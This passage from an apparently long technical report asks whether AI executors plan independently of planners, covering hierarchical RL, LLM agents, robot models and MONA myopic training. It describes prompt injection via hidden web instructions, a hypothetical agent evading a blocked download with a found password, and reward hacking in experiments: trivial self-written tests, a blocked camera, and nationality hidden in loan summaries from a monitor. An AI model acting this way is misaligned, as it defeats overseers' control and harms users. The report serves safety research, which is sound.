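1. It learns a value function V(s, g) from the recordings.
2. It trains a policy only on subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead. This "subpolicy" is the equivalent of an executor.
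3. It trains a second policy on distant goals, using the subpolicy as a teacher.

In the third stage, SAW takes a state s, the state w that the recording reached some steps later, and a distant goal g. It makes the new policy's choice for g more like the subpolicy's choice for w, but mainly if w is a useful step towards g. The measure of usefulness is V(w, g) − V(s, g), the increase in value from getting to w. The new policy π maximises:

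E[e^(αA(s,a,g)) log π(a | s, g) − e^(βA(s,w,g)) D(π(· | s, g), π_sub(· | s, w))]

The first term imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that seem good for reaching g. In the second term, D measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and A(s, w, g) measures how useful w is. The numbers α and β (here unrelated to the termination function) control how strongly the weights favour good actions and good subgoals. As the goal gets farther away, the differences between actions shrink and the teacher has more influence.

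In the warehouse, the subpolicy might have learned to push the crate west when the subgoal is "past the end of the shelf". From a recording in which the crate got past the shelf, the new policy would then learn to push west when the goal is "to the doorway". When the new policy acts, it receives only the final goal and works without the planner or the subpolicy. Zhou and Kao note that this training encourages planning invariance, the property that Myers and colleagues linked to success on distant goals.

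They compared SAW with six other methods on 20 sets of recordings. The tasks included mazes for a simulated ball, ant and humanoid, and object handling with a robot arm. SAW scored higher than HIQL on 14 of the 20 and was never more than three percentage points behind. In the ant maze that motivated the method, it succeeded in 90% of attempts. The table gives success rates for some of the harder tasks:

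| Task | Single policy, no subgoals | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2% | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm with drawer, window and buttons | 42% | 38% | 63% |
| Ant, giant maze, camera images | 1% | 6% | 10% |

Tasks in the giant humanoid maze can take up to 3,000 steps, so a single policy can contain much of what a planner would otherwise supply. On the last task, where training of the value function had become unstable for both SAW and HIQL, a different method without a planner reached 47%. SAW also depends on the recordings containing useful subgoals at the chosen distance. When they don't, a planner that can generate new subgoals may do better.

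SAW is designed to produce what this report calls stored planning. Its training compares subgoals by their value, and the finished policy maps a state and a goal directly to an action. Zhou and Kao didn't look inside the network for plans, so their results can't show whether it also learned to search.

### Reasons to merge the two parts

SAW is one of several attempts to get the benefits of a hierarchy without keeping it. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) also builds on HIQL and distils its two levels into one policy. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) keeps intermediate goals but rejects separate networks. It argues that an executor that receives only a subgoal loses track of the final goal and may choose worse actions, and that separate training prevents corrections from passing between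 the levels. The first objection is to information hiding, which Dayan and Hinton deliberately built into their design.

Developers also have performance reasons to keep a hierarchy. The best action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment, which makes it hard for one network to learn. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* argues that a planner and an executor each have a simpler job, so together they may perform better and handle new situations better. Researchers were still developing new hierarchical methods in September 2026. But these performance benefits don't guarantee that planning and execution will stay separate, since developers can drop the hierarchy whenever a single policy scores higher.

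### Freezing the executor

In option-critic, the executor changes because training on the task's reward keeps adjusting its weights. This doesn't happen to an executor that engineers train separately on subgoals and then freeze. The planner can learn to send it different subgoals, but can't turn it into a policy for the whole task. Even SAW leaves its subpolicy unchanged and trains a new network to do the planner's work.

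Developers then have an incentive to give up the separation. In HIRO, a frozen executor did worse on the harder navigation tasks than one that kept learning, so a developer who wanted the best score would have unfrozen it. A developer could also use a frozen executor to teach a single policy, as SAW does, and deploy that policy instead. To keep the roles apart, developers would have to accept any loss in performance.

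Freezing the executor's weights also preserves whatever it learned beforehand. If it learned to plan a crate's route while training on subgoals, it will still do so. But engineers would at least be examining a network that stays the same, unlike when both parts keep learning.

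## Do language-model agents and robots keep the two roles apart?

Many software agents and robots now use one language model as the planner and another model, or a second copy of the same one, as the executor. The planner writes its subgoals in ordinary language, so people can read them. Developers can also connect two existing models without training them on a shared reward, which avoids the pressure that makes learned options collapse. But a language model used as the executor may be able to plan a whole task by itself, and whether it does depends largely on what the surrounding software lets it change.

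These systems have real executors, so evidence from them applies more directly than results from Sokoban or chess. But that evidence is mostly about behaviour, and it doesn't show whether an executor also plans inside a single pass, as some language models do.

### Who writes the plan and who repairs it

Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe a common design for software agents, the plan-then-execute pattern. A capable language model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan before the agent uses any tools on the task. The plan may be a numbered list, or a structured file in which each step names a task and the tool it needs. The executor then receives one step at a time. It can be very simple or very capable:

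- A short program can go through the steps and call a fixed function for each.
- A small language model can match each step to a tool and fill in the tool's inputs.
- A full agent can work out for itself how to complete the step.

The short program can't plan at all. The full agent usually runs in a loop called ReAct, where a language model writes a thought, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. If it is given the step "book the cheapest flight to Oslo", it has to choose its own sequence of searches, comparisons and forms. So even when a system follows the planner-executor pattern exactly, its executor can still do a lot of planning.

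Developers use the pattern partly to save money, since the expensive planner runs only once or a few times. It also protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A web page might contain invisible text telling the agent to email the user's files to a stranger. A ReAct agent chooses its next action after reading the page, so it may follow the instruction. If the planner finished the plan before the agent read the page, the hidden text can't add a step, but it can still corrupt the information passed between steps. Del Rosario and colleagues also recommend giving the executor only the tool it needs for its current step. An executor adding up a bill would then have no access to email, whatever it might plan internally.

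A fixed plan can fail because it relies on the planner's guesses about what the executor will find. A website may have moved a form, or a search may return nothing. In the warehouse, the robot might be told to push the crate to the north doorway when a pallet now blocks that doorway. The robot could look for a gap beside the pallet, which is still part of carrying out its subgoal. It could also report the failure and let the planner choose the south doorway, or choose the south doorway itself.

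In the last case the executor has set a subgoal, and the written plan no longer describes what the system is doing. The two roles stay separate, however often the plan changes, as long as the executor returns every failure it can't fix within its subgoal to the planner instead of repairing the plan itself.

Each return of control to the planner requires another call to the expensive model. The planner also needs information about what went wrong, so it may read outside material that contains hidden instructions. Replanning therefore loses some of the protection of finishing the plan beforehand.

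### Agents that drift from their own plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether an agent follows a plan it is given when nothing forces it to. They used three open models on four sets of tasks. In this part of the study, a model wrote a plan, and a ReAct agent running the same model received it as text. The researchers then checked whether the agent carried out the steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

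On three of the four task sets, the agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. On the fourth, a set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68%. They followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. The exact percentages are uncertain because the automatic check agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed with each other about as little. But measurement error alone can't explain such a steep decline with length.

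A capable agent that receives a plan as advice therefore often goes its own way. The researchers compared this arrangement with four others that build the structure of the plan into the software:

- A fixed plan runs from start to finish without revision.
- A sequential plan runs one step at a time, and the system can revise the remaining steps after each result.
- A hierarchical plan has an orchestrator that splits the task into subgoals, gives them to workers and combines their results.
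- A search produces several complete plans, carries out each one and uses a judge to pick the best outcome.

The table shows success rates for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on ALFWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems:

| Arrangement | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReAct without a plan | 44% | 38% |
| ReAct with a plan as advice | 48% | 36% |
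| Fixed plan | 56% | 37% |
| Sequential plan | 63% | 40% |
| Hierarchical plan | 84% | 44% |
| Search | 92% | 40% |

The researchers tried all four arrangements on each benchmark. The best one for each raised success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. When the model chose an arrangement for each task itself, it reached 72% and 42%.

Search has an advantage because it attempts each task several times. To allow for this, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct agent three times per task and used the same judge to pick the best attempt. Search still scored 12 to 38 percentage points higher on ALFWorld, depending on the model. The hierarchical arrangement also reached 84% without running alternative plans.

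Plan quality explains little of the difference in success, which depended much more on how the system carried out the plan. A judge model scored each plan from 0 to 3. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 when a ReAct agent received them as advice and 2.53 in the search arrangement, even though the search arrangement succeeded almost twice as often. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success never exceeded 0.18.

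However, the study's "executors" do much of the planning themselves. The sequential executor revises its plan, and the search executor compares whole plans by their results. The fixed plan is closest to a strict split, and it brought the smallest gain on both sets of tasks. The study is good evidence for enforcing a plan's structure in software, but it also suggests that never replanning greatly reduces performance.

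### Good plans and failed clicks

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) separated the two roles more cleanly by giving the executor plans based on human experts' annotations. The 104 tasks, on live websites, included finding a shop's opening hours and adding an item to a wish list. The plans averaged about three subgoals each.

Even with these plans, the best of the three models, GPT-5 nano, completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of plans and succeeded at 36.4% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. These are small, cheap models from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026. But the plans were sound, so most failures must have come from execution.

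Many of GPT-5 nano's errors were basic. About 34% of its actions changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. In about 10% of failures, it repeated the same action more than three times. When it had to write out both the action and the target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a list of valid ones.

Fixing such errors would take better perception and tracking of what has already happened, but it wouldn't necessarily require an executor that plans further ahead. Developers could therefore make this kind of executor much more useful without giving it more of the planner's work.

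Aghzal and colleagues also added a separate check of whether the executor had completed a subgoal. If the executor kept failing, the system either continued from the last completed subgoal or returned to the planner for a new plan. One round of replanning substantially raised the shares of subgoals completed and tasks solved. The new plans were less like the human ones, but the executor could carry out more of their steps, probably because the planner now had information about how the site worked.

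The researchers recommend giving executors a way to signal uncertainty or request a new plan, instead of requiring them to click or type at every step. Without this option, an executor can return control only by failing, and it may do something harmful before the system detects the failure.

### HiPER: one model in both roles

The agents described so far used existing models. Two methods from 2026 instead use reinforcement learning to train language models for the two roles, and the methods divide the work very differently.

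*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model to choose both subgoals and actions. At each turn, the model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then the current subgoal, then an action. For the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", it might keep the subgoal "find a cup" for several turns, then switch to "clean the cup".

Training gives each of these outputs its own learning signal. For the decision to keep or switch, the signal is:

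A = (q − β) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

Here q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept its subgoal, and β is the probability it gave to switching. V_high(s) is the expected return after choosing a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return from continuing with the current subgoal o. Suppose these values are 0.8 and 0.6, and β is 0.3. If the model switches, the signal is 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.14. If it keeps its subgoal, the signal is −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06. In both cases, training makes switching more likely in that situation.

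The value of the last action in a subgoal also includes the return expected from the next subgoal onward, so training rewards the model for leaving things in a good state for later subgoals. Feudal reward hiding, by contrast, rewards the executor only for completing its order.

Peng and colleagues used HiPER to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The model succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The best earlier method, GiGPO, which has no hierarchy, reached 90.8% and 75.2%.

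Some of the benefit comes just from writing down subgoals. With a smaller model on ALFWorld, using HiPER's output format raised the success rate of PPO, a standard training method, from 68.2% to 81.3%, and that of GiGPO, another training method, from 86.7% to 91.1%. The full HiPER method reached 95.3%.

HiPER separates planning from execution only in format. The same weights generate the subgoal and the action, and the model can replace any subgoal at the next turn. HiPER has no separate planner to return to after a failure. An overseer can still read the subgoals, but they help predict behaviour only if the model keeps them.

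Peng's team found that switching became less frequent after an early period of exploration and did not collapse. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, trained using the published HiPER code. By the end of training, the model was replacing a subgoal that had lasted only one turn in 55% of turns on ALFWorld and 60% on WebShop, so most subgoals did little more than label the next action.

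Their remedy, which resembles the switching costs used for options, penalizes replacing a subgoal after one turn and also keeping one for too long. Subgoals then lasted about four turns on ALFWorld and three on WebShop, and success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only three training runs per method. As with options, the readable division of roles needed extra support in training.

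### CAHL: two models that train together

*Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026) describes CAHL, a method that keeps the planner and executor as separate models but trains them jointly. The planner writes the whole plan at once, giving a tool and its inputs for each step. The executor makes the calls and can refine the inputs using the results of earlier steps. For example, if one step looks up a customer's number and the next fetches that customer's orders, the executor can fill in the number once the first step returns it.

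The executor's reward depends only on whether its current call has the right format, has valid inputs and matches a reference answer. The planner's reward depends partly on how well the executor's calls turn out, so it learns to write steps the executor can carry out. This division of rewards is stricter than HiPER's.

The table gives overall scores on two tests of tool use, BFCL and API-Bank, and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that require several web searches. ToolRL is a single model trained by reinforcement learning, without a hierarchy:

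| Benchmark | ToolRL | Best earlier method tested | CAHL | CAHL's executor alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BFCL | 57.0 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 59.2 |
| API-Bank | 61.8 | 73.7 | 75.5 | 73.4 |
| Bamboogle | 72.0 | 73.6 | 75.2 | – |

CAHL's lead over the best earlier method is small on all three. As the last column shows, the executor lost only about two points without the planner, and on BFCL's multi-turn tasks it did better alone, scoring 20.5 compared with 18.8. Its training had rewarded it one call at a time, yet it could handle whole requests on its own. So a system can have a separate planner and an executor that would do nearly as well without it. The scores don't show how the executor chose its steps when working alone, and it may have just reacted to each result.

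Yang and colleagues also tried training one part while freezing the other. With the executor frozen, the system scored 50.3 on BFCL, below the single ToolRL model's score. It scored 53.3 with the planner frozen. HIRO's frozen executor also did worse on hard tasks, so this is another case where freezing the executor for inspection lowers performance.

One of their examples shows how an executor can make up information that its instructions leave out. A user gave a password and asked for a new symptom to be added to a medical profile. In a comparison system whose parts had not been trained together, the planner wrote only "Update the user's medical profile with the new symptom." The tool required a password, so the executor invented "password123". CAHL's planner included the real password. Joint training is one way to prevent such errors, but the executor could also have returned the incomplete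 step to the planner, as Aghzal's team recommends.

### Robots that write down their next move

Many humanoid robots pair a planning model with an action model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The action model is usually a robot policy like OpenVLA.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a system that pairs a planner with an action model. The planner, which the report calls the orchestrator, breaks a task into steps, sends them to the action model in ordinary language and decides when each step is complete. For the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", it might check the weather forecast and send the instruction "pack the rain jacket into the luggage".

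The action model can reason before it acts by writing out thoughts that divide the instruction into steps lasting a few seconds, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe". It can divide these further into movements such as closing the gripper. It therefore sets its own subgoals, one level below the planner's, much like the middle managers in feudal reinforcement learning.

The action model also repairs its own plans. In one test, a humanoid robot was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. The action model's next thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. During the task, it had also gone from picking up a ball to putting it in the bag without a separate check that the grasp had worked. The upper-level plan to pack the objects stayed the same, but no planner chose these steps.

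Turning on the written thoughts produced what the report calls a "sizable improvement" on tasks with several steps. This was measured mainly by progress scores, which give partial credit for unfinished tasks, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that more tasks were completed. The report attributes the improvement to the model using its knowledge of language and images to break a complicated instruction into short steps, which are easier to turn into movement.

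People can also read the robot's written thoughts to see what it is about to do, so an executor that plans in writing is easier to supervise than one that plans only in its activations. But these thoughts may not include everything the network computes when it produces a movement.

Reasoning in the action model did not replace the planner. On eight longer tasks, the action model working alone reached progress scores of up to 44%, while the full system often came close to 80%. The researchers also compared two planners with the same action model:

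| Cause of failure in subtasks | General-purpose planner | Planner specialized for robots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action model fails at the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans, whereas on websites most tasks remained unfinished even with good plans. Which role matters more seems to depend on which part of the system is weaker. The action model also failed less often with the better planner, perhaps because it received clearer or easier instructions.

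Google DeepMind kept the two roles separate in its next generation of robot models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one model that plans tasks lasting several minutes, tracks progress and coordinates with an action model that can control a whole humanoid body. The system can correct itself when a step fails. The announcement says the robots "reason through every movement", but it does not report how much this reasoning helps.

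The planner can also work with action models from other companies or researchers. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that it hands movement over to "any given" action model. The planner's written steps are then even weaker evidence of how the executor works, because the same instruction could go to a model that follows learned habits or to one that plans at length.

### Working around a restriction

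A capable model may also respond to an obstacle in ways that nobody wanted. Suppose a step in the plan is to download a report, and the website blocks access. An executor that kept to its role would return the step to the planner. A general agent might instead try a password it had read in an earlier file, or look for a copy on an unapproved site. The written plan would stay the same, so an overseer who read only the plan would not notice what the agent had done. Relying on a general agent in the executor's role to hand back control when it is blocked is therefore risky. A safer way to make it stop is to use software that removes its other options, such as tools it doesn't need for the current step.

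## Does rewarding only the next step prevent planning?

Removing an executor's tools limits what it can do, whatever it has planned. Engineers could also try to stop it from learning to plan. If they rewarded each action only for its immediate result, the executor would not be rewarded in training for accepting a loss now to get a larger benefit later.

Rewarding only the next step discourages some long-range strategies, but it doesn't reliably prevent internal planning. The reward for a step can reflect what an overseer expects that step to lead to, and the executor may have learned to look ahead before this training began.

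### What the shorter objective leaves out

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return from each step i onward:

E[rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …]

The myopic objective keeps only the first term:

E[rᵢ]

Suppose the crate on the south side of the shelf is three squares from the doorway, counting along the grid and ignoring the shelf. The robot earns 1 for a push that moves the crate a square closer and −1 for a push that moves it a square farther away. Pushing east earns 1 but jams the crate, so the total stays at 1. Pushing west earns −1, but the next four pushes can earn 1 each, for a total of 3. Without discounting, west scores higher under the ordinary objective (3 versus 1), while east scores higher under the myopic objective (1 versus −1).

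Myopic training therefore removes the signal that would teach the robot to push west. It doesn't penalize predicting what happens after a push, so a network that already makes such predictions can keep making them. It also doesn't guarantee that the network has no world model, because Richens and colleagues' theorem on next-step goals covers only what can be inferred from an agent's choices.

### Adding an overseer's judgement

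A robot that always makes the best immediate push would be of little use around shelves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method that keeps the short objective but makes it more useful. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer estimates how much each action improves the agent's future prospects, and training adds this estimate, rᴬ, to the immediate reward:

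E[rᵢ + rᴬᵢ]

In the warehouse, an overseer who knows the way round the shelf might expect future rewards of 4 after a push west and 0 after a push east. Adding these to the immediate rewards now makes west worth −1 + 4 = 3 and east worth 1 + 0 = 1. The robot learns to push west even though it is trained on one push at a time.

The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or a model trained on people's ratings, but its approval must not depend on observing what the action led to.

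Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, not internal planning. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want. It is multi-step when the reward depends on at least two actions that would not earn it separately, such as disabling a check and then breaking the rule it enforced.

Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper describes what an agent has an incentive to control when it chooses an action. The agent has an incentive to control a state or reward if controlling it directly would help the agent do better on its objective. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, these incentives cover the current state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, they cover only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

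The proof follows chains of cause and effect. An action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on, and each state affects a reward. All of those rewards count towards the choice of action under the ordinary objective, but the later ones don't under MONA, so the agent gains nothing by influencing them or the states that produce them.

The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. The theorem describes what the objective rewards, not what a trained network computes, so a network could predict the distant future even though the objective doesn't reward controlling it.

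### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness and validity, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

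Farquhar and colleagues used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained ten agents with each method. The model was already good at such problems, so they made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training let the program's reward influence how the agent wrote tests, while MONA trained each stage only on its own reward.

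After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agents got more reward in training but did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

The agent got no more reward for writing an easy test than for writing a thorough one. An easy test helped only later, when the program had to pass it, and MONA didn't include that later benefit in the reward for writing the test. But MONA can't prevent a hack that needs only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests.

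The camera experiment involved longer sequences of actions. An agent moved around a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole, earning 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and losing 0.01 per step, for up to 50 steps. The episode ended when a camera detected a box entering the hole, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But it could first block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole.

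The main version stored values in a table, which let the researchers set exactly how many future steps counted (the horizon). They based the approval on a policy that delivered one box as intended. With a one-step horizon, the agent didn't learn to block the camera, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Until a box is one push from the hole, every move receives the same 0.01 penalty, so a myopic agent has no reason to prefer one move to another.

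The researchers repeated the experiment with a neural network. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released results. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. These figures confirm the original comparison, but they come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

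Heath also replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to recognize intended and hacking behaviour. The best agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that rarely finishes the task has few chances to hack the reward. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe with full training.

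### Approval based on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues' third experiment shows how MONA's protection can fail. A language model summarized a made-up loan application, then used only that summary to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The correct decision matched the applicant's finances in 70% of cases and their nationality in every case. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

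With ordinary training, the agent reached more than 0.4. It had learned to write more negative summaries for applicants of the nationality it should reject, without naming the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's decisions changed too. The MONA agent reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

The researchers then changed how MONA's approval worked. They gave the summary to a frozen model, had that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval instead of rating the summary directly. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Training still optimized one step at a time, but the reward for each step now depended on what happened at the next one.

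Farquhar and colleagues recommend that overseers base approval on whether a plan seems good to them. The safest approach is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help them do so. This is restrictive because overseers have to know a complete solution. They can allow more strategies by judging whether an action would help the agent, without seeing what the agent does next.

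Simulating the rest of the task is riskier, because it can lead the overseer to reward the first step of a hack that nobody has noticed. If the overseer actually runs the whole task and uses the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. For example, engineers who scored the warehouse robot's pushes by whether the crate eventually arrived would restore the long-range training signal they had removed.

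### How myopically trained policies can still look ahead

Farquhar and colleagues state that agents trained myopically "can still have policies that work over longer time horizons". They compare this with language models, which learn to predict one token at a time but can write coherent paragraphs.

One reason an agent rewarded only for the next step might still plan is that it may have learned to look ahead in earlier training. A language model used as an executor has already learned from huge amounts of text, including plans, arguments and computer programs. Myopic training doesn't reward it for far-sighted behaviour, but it also puts no pressure on it to lose an ability that doesn't reduce its immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might also pursue a reward hack because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training.

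Myopic training can sometimes undo learned behaviour. In one version of the camera experiment, the researchers started with a neural network that always hacked the reward, then trained it with MONA. It learned to deliver a single box in about as many training steps as a network trained from scratch. But the approval directly favoured the intended behaviour over the hack, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to planning that helped the agent earn approval. It also doesn't show whether the network retained the ability to hack.

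Earning the reward may also require foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best expected future return, myopic training leads to a policy that is optimal for the ordinary objective. The crate example meets this condition because the values of 3 and 1 equal the totals under the ordinary objective. In familiar layouts, an executor could learn which pushes the overseer approves of, which would be stored planning. In an unfamiliar layout, it would have to work out which push an informed overseer would favour, and it could do that by planning the route.

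Leela may be an example of a system trained only on the next step, because it learned to match a search's choice of a single move. However, it also learned to estimate who would win.

CAHL's executor could handle whole requests without its planner. This may be partly because it was already a trained language model, and partly because its rewards were far-sighted, since the reference answers it had to match came from complete solutions.

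A shorter horizon doesn't always produce less far-sighted results, either. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example where an agent that considers one step gets the best possible total of 91, while an agent that considers two gets −91, because the best immediate choice is also the best long-term choice. An agent could similarly start a reward hack by accident because the first step looks good in the short term, though Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

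MONA's experiments measured behaviour and didn't test for plans inside networks. The agent in the main camera experiment used a table instead of a network.

### Blocking the signal between tokens

Language models offer a more direct test, because researchers can control which parts of a network's computation learn from later results. A transformer produces a set of activations for each token, and later tokens can read them. Although each prediction has its own score, ordinary training also adjusts the computation at one token to improve predictions at later ones. If ℓᵢ is the error in the prediction made at token i, and θᵢ stands for the weights as used there, the training signal is:

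∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂θᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₂/∂θᵢ + …

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) kept only the first term. Their myopic models could still read earlier activations, but training no longer adjusted those activations to help predict later tokens.

The comparison distinguishes two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help now. In the other explanation, which Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, information that helps predict the next token also happens to help predict later ones. Myopic training removes the incentive for pre-caching but leaves breadcrumbs.

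They first built a task that strongly favours pre-caching. A small two-layer transformer receives a random number x at each position. Usually it only has to repeat the number, but with probability p it has to output a sum based on the previous ten:

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

Computing all ten sines at once is hard for such a small network. It is much easier to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it in case the network needs it.

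At p = 0.3, the ordinary model's error was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while a model that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.26. At p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines the ordinary model could store would never be used, but its error was still far lower than the myopic model's (0.096 compared with 1.10). Probes confirmed that the ordinary model's first layer computed the sine of the current number.

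The effect on ordinary text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch with each method. The ordinary model's error was 3.28 and the myopic model's was 3.40. A third version that couldn't read earlier tokens scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. Most of the useful information in the ordinary model's activations must therefore have been breadcrumbs.

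The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia family of models, up to the largest one tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning for later words increases with scale. But the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training, so some of what they had learned about preparing for later tokens may have survived the myopic training.

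Arithmetic depended more on pre-caching. A GPT-2 model with ordinary training multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit one correctly 99% of the time, compared with 26% for the myopic model. Wu and colleagues also added zeros to the numbers, which gave the models more tokens to process but no new information. The ordinary model improved, apparently because it used the extra tokens to compute. The myopic model got worse, and its accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%.

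### Features with no immediate use

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) extended this work in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. One of their tasks begins with random tokens, and the model then has to output the tokens that most often followed "A". One layer can mark each token that follows an "A", and the next can count the marked tokens. The marks don't help to predict the next random token, so myopic training doesn't reward making them, and their myopic models failed to learn the task.

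They also trained very small models on children's stories. The average error was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes detected parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both kinds of model, so the myopic models had learned simple syntax. Their higher error seems to come from more complex properties of the stories.

This gap is much larger than GPT-2's, though the models and texts were different. Rofin and colleagues also used a stricter method. Wu and colleagues had still used later tokens' errors to train the weights that convert earlier activations into a form those tokens can read, a signal the stricter method blocked too. The size of the gap from myopic training therefore depends partly on which connections the engineers cut.

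Even when the signal from later tokens is blocked, a model can still learn features that have no immediate use. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a feature that helps at one position can also appear where it doesn't help. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. They found that a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented squares even when those squares had no effect on the next legal moves. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed to these representations.

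In Gemma 2, a larger language model, features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to predicting up to five tokens ahead than features that mainly affected the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation and is another reason not to treat readable information about later tokens as evidence of a plan. But *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to predict the next token can show non-myopic behaviour when a task demands it.

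An executor with memory has a similar connection between steps. Suppose engineers set its discount factor to zero but train it on sequences of actions, with training signals passing back through its memory. Each action earns only its immediate reward, but training can still adjust what the executor computes and stores at one step to help it at the next. To prevent this, engineers would also have to block the signals passing back through memory.

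That might discourage an executor from using spare moves to think, as the Sokoban agent did when it paced. But it wouldn't stop the executor from planning within a single step, because the myopic signal still trains all the layers that choose the current action.

### Rewarding moves, subgoals or the whole job

Engineers could reward the warehouse robot for each push, for each subgoal it reaches or for a whole shift's deliveries. Each choice trains a different amount of foresight:

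| What earns the reward | What training favours | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Each push, scored by distance | The push that brings the crate closest at once | The robot jams crates unless the planner specifies every detour |
| Each push, with approval | Pushes that the overseer expects to help | The robot misses good routes that the overseer doesn't recognize |
| Each subgoal | Any series of pushes that reaches the subgoal | The robot may leave the crate badly placed for the next subgoal |
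| The whole job | Anything that raises the final count | No built-in limit on the score, but the robot may cheat the measure |

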